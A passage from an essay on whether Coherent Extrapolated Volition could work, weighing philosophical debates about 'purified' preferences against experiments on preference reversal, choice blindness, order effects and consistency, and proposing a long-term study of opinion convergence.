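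Perhaps rationality requires SuperReasoner to settle on one food and stick to it, since people with changeable preferences can lose money. Thoma (2020) takes this possibility seriously in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* but points out that it would not help the economists. If SuperReasoner chooses arbitrarily, they cannot know which food he would pick. Even if they knew, his pick would not show that the ordinary customer had preferred that food all along.

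Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to choose the cheapest, and we can safely say they would rather pay less. Fred's mistake about the boxes is of this kind, because the diamond is in box B whatever he thinks. Their argument therefore allows an AI to correct mistakes about facts, but it undermines the further assumption that correcting them will reveal a complete ranking of the person's preferences.

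### Consistency without an inner agent

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. His example is a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. We don't need a theory of how her mind produces preferences to say that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden responded in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that the example makes sense only if one assumes an inner agent.

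In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) tries to break this deadlock by separating two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly, so purified preferences need a mechanism in the person that can do this. On the structural idea, people are rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came to have them, so a friend could point out the clashes and suggest how to resolve them.

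Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of an imaginary version of the person who meets the requirements of consistency and is otherwise as close to the actual person as possible. No part of the actual person has to be consistent already. Beck compares this to tidying a room, whereas the search for an inner agent is like peeling an onion.

In Hausman's example, a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Consistency then requires her to intend to choose fruit. She intends to choose cake instead, and replacing that one intention removes the inconsistency.

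The definition avoids the charge that purification relies on bad psychology, but the preferences it uses are now hypothetical. Thoma explains that such preferences can be a poor guide, since if people knew everything ever published, they might not want to read, even though reading may be well worth their time now. She thinks hypothetical preferences have a claim on us only if they come from the person's present fundamental desires by sound reasoning that doesn't change those desires. Beck instead treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, not as what their good consists in, and preferences the woman doesn't have can still be evidence about her good.

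Neither answer is easy to apply to CEV. Yudkowsky's AI may consult a version of the person who has had fifty more years to grow up, and those years could change the fundamental desires that Thoma wants to hold fixed. Beck's version of the person differs from the actual one only as much as consistency requires, which is far less than CEV permits. To use Beck's answer, the AI's designers would also need some idea of what is good for people that doesn't depend on what people would want.

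### Many ways to repair one cycle

Structural rationality requires consistency but often does not determine how to achieve it. The woman with the cake could become consistent either by switching to fruit or by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Each takes one change, so the two resulting versions of her are equally close to the original, though one wants fruit and the other still wants cake.

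The pizza eater's cycle shows the same problem with nothing else to distract from it. Reversing any one of its three comparisons gives a different consistent ranking:

| Comparison reversed | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |

Each topping comes first in one ranking, second in another and last in the third. Someone trying to satisfy the eater's purified preference could therefore justify serving any of the three. Taking a majority vote of the rankings on each pair of toppings doesn't help, because it restores the original cycle.

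Beck proposes two ways to break such ties. One is to look at more of the person's attitudes. Dropping her concern for health would clash with the woman's exercise, her medical appointments and her regret after each binge, so she would need to make many more changes. Similarly, if the pizza eater holds one preference much more weakly than the others, it would be natural to reverse that one. An AI that could read minds would have far more of this evidence than any economist and might resolve many preference cycles.

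If some repairs are still equally close, Beck would choose between them using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. These beliefs would not override preferences that were already consistent. This is sensible for a doctor or a government adviser. In CEV, however, the designers' beliefs about a good life would settle the questions on which a person's own wants are divided, and Yudkowsky proposed CEV so that programmers would not have to supply such beliefs. The AI could instead use the person's own beliefs about what is good for people, but these are among the attitudes it is trying to make consistent.

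### What changes if the AI can decline to answer

Economists want to use purified preferences to judge which policy is better, so a tie is a failure for them, but CEV can accept a tie as a result. Suppose Clara has ten separate cycles of three options each and a thousand other comparisons that are consistent and unconnected with the cycles. The smallest repair reverses one comparison in each cycle, which can be done in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. All of these repairs agree on the thousand other comparisons, and each comparison within a cycle is kept in two-thirds of them. An AI that required 95% agreement could act on the thousand and leave the cycles unresolved.

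The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a similar rule for welfare economics. After discarding clearly mistaken choices, they count option A as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choice depends on something like the cafeteria display, they leave open which is better. Infante and colleagues object that Bernheim and Rangel are still looking for context-independent preferences. Thoma defends the rule by arguing that conflicting choices may show only that a person's underlying desires are too imprecise to rank the options. On her reading, leaving the question open describes the person accurately and requires no inner agent. A defender of CEV can use this argument almost unchanged.

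CEV as Yudkowsky defined it does not assume an inner rational agent. He conceded that people are inconsistent, and he did not promise a complete ranking. But someone does assume such an agent if they expect CEV to answer every question, or if they describe extrapolation as discovering what people really wanted all along.

Enoch's challenge also has less force here. In the LessWrong discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's 1994 paper, a commenter quotes part of Enoch's argument and is unsure how relevant it is to CEV. The doubt is reasonable, because Enoch argues against the claim that idealised desires make things valuable. An AI's designers could follow extrapolated wants because they are good evidence of value, or because people would accept them as a fair basis for action, without making that claim.

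Sobel's and Rosati's objections partly apply. No simulated Clara has to judge every possible life, because the AI can compare many partly informed Claras and act where they agree. But Yudkowsky's later version gives the improved people everything the AI knows, which is close to the single all-knowing standpoint that Sobel thinks impossible. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, gives a reason to prefer the version with partly informed Claras. He defends accounts based on accurate information and reasonable consistency, but considers the version with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability untenable. He argues that most people's inconsistencies are limited enough to work around. If someone would pay between $4 and $9 for something depending on how a seller asks, they gain from buying it at $3 and lose from buying it at $10, even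 though nobody can say whether they gain at $6.

The problem of authority is more serious for CEV than for a theory of welfare, because an AI that relies on an alien judge may rearrange someone's life, while a philosopher who does so may end up with a false theory. CEV can decline to answer when the extrapolated Claras disagree, but this doesn't protect the actual Clara when they all agree on a verdict she would find incomprehensible. In that case, CEV has to rely on Yudkowsky's imprecise discount for distance.

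Inaction can also influence people. The cafeteria director cannot avoid influencing customers by refusing to decide where the food goes, because it has to go somewhere. An AI that can reshape the world is in a similar position while it keeps running, since people will plan around what it permits and prevents. Shutting down would end that influence, but it would also prevent the AI from doing anything else.

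Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure arises even earlier. An AI must choose a way to extrapolate Clara's wants before it can find that they have no coherent extrapolation, and with a different procedure it might have found one.

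## How incoherent people are in experiments

How many of Clara's wishes an AI could safely act on depends on how coherent people are. Critics of CEV can point to experiments in which a trivial change in how or when someone asks a question changes the answer. Defenders can point to others in which most people's choices nearly fit a single ranking, or in which people who see a conflict between their choices resolve it. Most of these experiments were short, and none followed people through long reflection, which limits what either side can conclude from them.

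### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described an inconsistency now known as preference reversal. Suppose Clara can have either a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $100. When she chooses between them, she takes the first, because she will probably win something. But when she names a fair price for each, she says $8 for the first and $12 for the second, because she focuses on the $100. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that many people's choices and prices conflict in this way.

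If Clara will trade at the prices she named, a dealer can use her as a money pump. He can sell her the long shot for $12, exchange it for the safer gamble, which she prefers, and buy that back for $8. She ends up with no gamble and $4 less. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flaws in the psychologists' methods caused the effect, and in 1979 they tried to eliminate it. They paid participants real money, but the reversals persisted.

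An AI that studied Clara's choices would therefore rank the gambles in the opposite order from an AI that studied her prices, even though all her answers were sincere. But the gambles are worth $9 and $10 on average, so it matters little which she gets. If the safer one paid $1,000, she would surely choose it and price it higher. Preference reversals show that close comparisons can depend on how the question is asked, but they don't show how many of a person's important comparisons are close.

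People's choices can also depend on when they are asked. Beck cites an experiment in which workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar that they would receive at noon a week later. Their choice depended on whether the experimenters asked them early or late in the afternoon. This is a milder version of Marcello's worry that someone's answer to a moral dilemma might depend on whether they have just had coffee.

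### Philosophers and the order of cases

Marcello also suspected that people's moral conclusions depend on the order in which they encounter the arguments. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested something close to this. They asked professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities to judge pairs of imaginary cases. In one pair, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man into its path. The order of the cases affected people's judgments, and the philosophers were no more resistant to this effect than the other participants. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

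This last result matters most for CEV. A person could later use their principles to correct a verdict on one case that order had affected, but if order also affects the principles, an accident at the start can influence every later judgement that relies on them.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the cases, had held a stable opinion beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issue.

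These results count against the hope that people will stop being swayed by order once they have heard of such effects. But they don't test the best version of that hope, in which people see how order changes their own answers. A philosopher who knows that order influences people in general may still assume her own answer is sound. Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not show her what she would have said if the cases had come in the opposite order, because she took the survey only once. An AI with a simulation of her could show her both answers, and she might then treat the difference as an error.

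### Defending an opinion one never gave

In the most striking experiment supporting the critics, people argued for the opposite of views they had given a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people walking through a park a survey that asked them to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half of them rated general principles. The rest rated opinions on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

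The survey was on a clipboard, with the original statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to the back of the board. This exposed the same statements with some of their meanings reversed, next to the participant's own ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were now next to reversed statements.

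Participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. About 69% missed at least one. Hall and colleagues gave transcripts of what these people went on to argue to three raters who did not know the original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgement, 53% of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original view.

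Indifference does not explain the missed reversals. They had moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals than others, but politically active people did catch more of the reversals on current issues.

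Arguing for a view can also affect people afterwards. *Self-delivered misinformation* combined a similar trick with a memory test. When participants had accepted a false version of an earlier answer, 68% of their later answers moved towards the false version. Participants also changed 19% of the answers that nobody had tampered with, so some of the movement was ordinary forgetting. Values may be harder to change than memories, but *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback on a political survey made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for a while. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports from three studies that the same kind of trick can change religious attitudes.

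Other teams have found weaker or more ambiguous effects. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used political statements in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, although earlier Swedish work had found one. Their participants were also less confident about the swapped answers, even when they did not report the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened when the experimenters presented a false choice, whether or not they mentioned it. They conclude that people often notice the swap but hesitate to say so. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, ran three experiments in which participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

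Reluctance to contradict an experimenter could also explain some of the missed reversals in the park. Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy by telling people that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. After the experiment, they gave people several chances to say that they had noticed something. They report that people who had missed the trick seemed surprised when they learned of it. Probably some participants noticed and kept quiet, while others lost track of their opinion.

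Whether Clara notices the swap matters to CEV. If she notices and argues for the wrong side out of politeness, she still holds her original opinion. An AI that could read her mind would find it, but one that took her word would get it wrong. If she doesn't notice, her opinion at that moment depends partly on a slip of paper, and even a perfect reading of her mind might find only the reversed view. Hall and colleagues are unwilling to conclude that half the Swedish population has no real attitude to the main moral issues of the day, and suggest that some of the flexibility might be openness to changing one's mind on hard questions.

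### What asking and choosing do to a person

Choice blindness depends on deception, but the critics claim that even ordinary questions and decisions have the side effect of changing the person who considers them. Psychologists have tested this for questions by asking a random group of people whether they intend to do something, then comparing what they do with what people who weren't asked do. In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that students were more likely to vote if they had been asked beforehand whether they expected to. A larger experiment in 2003 did not find the effect. Meta-analyses covering many kinds of behaviour, from exercise to giving blood, have since found a small effect on average.

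So asking people what they intend to do seems to change what some of them do. If asking raises turnout from 60% to 63%, at least three people in every hundred acted differently because of the question. The others may have acted as they would have anyway, which is what the toy model of side effects would predict for people far from the threshold. But the experiments usually ask about one intention, while an extrapolation would put thousands of questions to the same simulated person. We don't know whether so many small effects would cancel out or build up.

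In a method that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists long took this as proof that choosing something makes people like it more.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's liking changed. Suppose Clara's steady liking is 6 out of 10 for a mug and 5 for a lamp, but her ratings vary a little from day to day. She happens to rate both at 5.5, so the experimenter treats them as tied and lets her choose one. She takes the mug because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her most likely scores are 6 and 5. The gap has grown by a point although her liking is the same, and her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

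One solution is to have a control group give both sets of ratings before choosing. Their choice comes too late to affect either set, so any widening of the gap must come from the flaw that Chen and Risen identified. If the gap grows by 1 point in the control group and by 1.3 in the main group, choosing accounts for only 0.3. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled studies that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change what people like.

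If choosing something can lead people to prefer it, the influence of early accidents would be harder to detect. If Clara picks one of two equally good careers on a whim, she may come to prefer it because she picked it. Someone who examined her a year later would find a stable preference and might assume she had always had it. The preference could survive much further reflection and still depend on the whim.

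### How nearly people's choices fit one ranking

The experiments described so far look for inconsistency where psychologists expect to find it. A fairer way to measure how consistent people are is to give them varied choices and count the conflicts. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013) with 1,182 adults from a panel meant to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

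Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. A computer would pay out only one account, with equal chances for each, so dividing the points evenly was safe and favouring one account was a gamble. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer selected one decision and paid the person €0.25 per point for it.

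Suppose Clara divides a budget between points in a red account and points in a blue one. In one decision, the whole budget would buy 100 red points or 50 blue points, and she takes 20 red and 40 blue. In another, the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, she could have had the bundle she chose the other time for 80% of her budget, so no ranking that puts more points above fewer can explain both choices. Her consistency score is the largest fraction to which the experimenters can cut her budgets in their analysis and find no conflict, which here is 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

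The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so removing all conflicts from a typical person's choices meant cutting the budgets by about 12%. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier version with 50 decisions. Choi and colleagues found modestly lower scores among older people (by about 5 percentage points) and among poorer and less educated people (by about 3 points each).

A person can get a high score without choosing sensibly. Someone who put every point in the red account would score a perfect 1, even if blue was sometimes cheaper and just as likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The swap should make no difference, because the accounts are equally likely to pay. The average score fell to 0.733.

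A person can also be consistent by following a simple rule, and Choi and colleagues note that the preference ranking inferred from such choices may not be the person's true one. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in which people imagined sharing money with their best friend. Among 148 participants, 43% said they had tried to share fairly and 29% said they had tried to make the total as large as possible. Either rule can produce consistent choices without an inner rational agent.

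The sharing test confirmed that people's choices are far from random. Nitsch and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants by drawing at random from the real participants' choices, and over 99.9% of the simulated participants failed the consistency test. The real participants scored reliably higher on consistency.

Nitsch and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the score measures a lasting trait, and they concluded that it does so poorly. When they split the Dutch participants' choices into two halves, the agreement between the two scores was about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect. Across all their data, the average of everyone's scores predicted a person's second score about twice as well as that person's own first score did. They suspect this is because most people are fairly consistent, so their scores differ too little. The score's unreliability complicates a 2014 finding by Choi and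 colleagues that links a higher score to 15–19% more household wealth. But it would help the defence of CEV if most people were about equally consistent.

A defender can fairly conclude that most adults' choices about small sums come close to fitting some ranking. But the test gives only weak evidence about their values, because scoring well takes only a steady attitude to risk, or to sharing with a friend. Clara could score 0.95 and still not know how to weigh freedom against security.

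### Whether people repair a conflict they can see

CEV depends more on what people do when they discover a conflict than on how consistent they are now. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They call a choice a mistake if it breaks a principle and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding the conflict.

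In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants first considered six standard rules for choosing between gambles. One was transitivity, which says that someone who picks gamble A over B and B over C must pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves, knowing that the decision might affect their pay. About 85% accepted each rule. To check whether people were just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10% accepted those.

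People then made 33 choices between gambles that the experimenters had selected to lead them to break the principles. People who had accepted a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters then showed people each conflict between a principle they had accepted and their choices. People could change the choices, drop the principle, do both, or leave everything as it was.

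There were 468 conflicts with the standard principles. In 47% of them, people changed their choices to fit the principle, and in 13% they dropped the principle. They left 37% unresolved. The results varied a great deal between principles, as this selection shows:

| Rule the person had accepted | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
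| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Its opposite | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Its opposite | 16 | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks onion from three toppings still pick onion when mushroom is no longer on offer. Dominance requires choosing one gamble over another if, for any given prize, it gives at least as good a chance of beating that prize. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles not change when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

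Transitivity is the most important of these for CEV, because breaking it produces cycles like the pizza eater's. People who saw that they had broken it usually changed their choices, and nobody changed their choices to fit the opposite rule. This is the best evidence for the defenders' claim that reflection makes people more coherent, though it comes from few conflicts between people's choices and the rule.

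The evidence on independence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. Participants changed choices that broke independence to fit it 31% of the time, and they changed choices that broke the opposite rule to fit that rule just as often. Some of them may have deferred to whatever rule was on the screen.

Among people with above-average scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, 27% changed their choices to fit independence and 30% dropped it. Among those with lower scores, 36% changed their choices to fit it and 17% dropped it. If careful thought led people to independence, we would expect the higher scorers to side with it more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard these correlations as only suggestive. Still, independence is one of the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the result gives no support to the idea that reflection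 would turn people into maximisers of expected utility.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed the finding in the same direction in *Reconsidering mistakes*, a replication that reanalysed the original data and added a preregistered experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard principles. They also found evidence that people treat violations of transitivity and irrelevant alternatives as mistakes, but found none for the other four principles. The new experiment concentrated on irrelevant alternatives, so the result for transitivity seems to rest on the original 41 conflicts.

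Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other principles may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If so, a person who could think better might resolve more of these conflicts, as CEV supposes. But people may instead understand the principles and not feel bound by them in every case, and *Reconsidering mistakes* does not settle which explanation is right. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people break such principles by mistake or on purpose, and says that the two main methods both involve some "education" or "preaching".

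Tiredness may explain some of the conflicts that people left unresolved. In a version of the experiment where making one's own choice cost a dollar, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last. An AI could give a simulated Clara as much rest as she needed.

How people reflect also seems to matter. Nitsch and colleagues invited their participants back about five months later and let 97 of them revise some of their earlier choices. The average consistency score fell slightly, though Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge that another team had found an improvement with a different set-up. Nitsch's participants saw only one choice at a time, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck placed the conflicting choices beside a principle that the person had accepted. Looking at a decision again may achieve little unless the person can also see what it conflicts with.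 CEV's improved people would see those conflicts if they knew themselves as well as Yudkowsky's later version supposes.

An AI might not be able to predict even a successful repair, since the 66% who restored transitivity include everyone who broke their cycle, wherever they broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to study which way people's choices moved. For CEV, it would help to know whether the same person would break the same cycle at the same place on another day.

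### An experiment on convergence

Nobody in these experiments reflected for long. A philosopher whose answer today depends on the order of two cases might reach the same view from either order after a year of thought. The participants in the park might have recovered their original opinions by evening. These inconsistencies are therefore poor evidence that people would fail to settle on stable views after long, informed reflection.

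The fact that people repair a few inconsistent choices between gambles also doesn't show that reflection would settle their moral values. A person gives up little by changing a gamble when the largest prize is $30. But suppose Clara believes she should never lie to a friend, and also that she should comfort a dying friend with a lie. To become consistent, she has to give up something she cares about. She might give up either belief, or decide that she would rather live with the conflict.

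A direct test would be to give people the same arguments in different orders and see whether they reach the same view. Researchers could recruit 800 volunteers and choose a question on which thoughtful people disagree, such as how much animal suffering matters compared with human suffering. Each volunteer would privately rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to hear ten arguments, one a month, in one order or the reverse. The volunteers would have time to read, question advocates of both sides, and discuss each argument with others in their own group. After the tenth argument, they would have two more months to go back over any of the material.

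The researchers would record opinions every month and compare the groups' averages. With 400 people in each group, and individual answers typically about 25 points from the average, they could estimate the gap to within about 3.5 points. If the gap shrank from 12 points to 1 by the end, that would be good evidence that the order of these arguments has little lasting effect on the average opinion. If the gap were still 12 points after everyone had heard the same ten arguments, Marcello's suspicion would be correct for this question.

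Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would spend as much time in discussion but hear none of the ten arguments, which would show how far opinions drift without them. The other would learn about order effects at the start and see how the first few arguments had affected people who heard them in different orders. If the order of the arguments no longer affected this group's final views but still affected those of the uninstructed groups, that would support the claim that people correct for order effects once they understand them.

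Equal averages could still hide path dependence in individuals. Suppose one order raises half the people's scores by 10 points compared with the other order, and lowers the rest by 10. The groups' averages would match even though the order affected everyone. Comparing people who started with similar views and backgrounds would reveal some of this. But a volunteer can hear the arguments for the first time only once, so only a simulation could run Clara through both orders. A human experiment can therefore test CEV's assumption about groups more thoroughly than its assumption about each person.

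Keeping people in the study would be difficult. Only 97 of the 148 participants in Nitsch and colleagues' study returned after five months, though they had not been told to expect a follow-up. If the volunteers who found the arguments most upsetting dropped out, those who remained might agree more than the original groups would have. The researchers would need to keep paying volunteers to report their opinions, even if those volunteers stopped attending.

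The researchers would also have to select the ten arguments, and an error in all ten would mislead both groups equally. A year is short compared with the decades that Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate. The monthly records would help by showing whether the gap shrank or grew as people thought for longer. If it halved every three months, longer reflection would probably bring the groups closer still. A gap that started to widen after the sixth month would suggest how far an AI could extrapolate on such a question before it had to stop.
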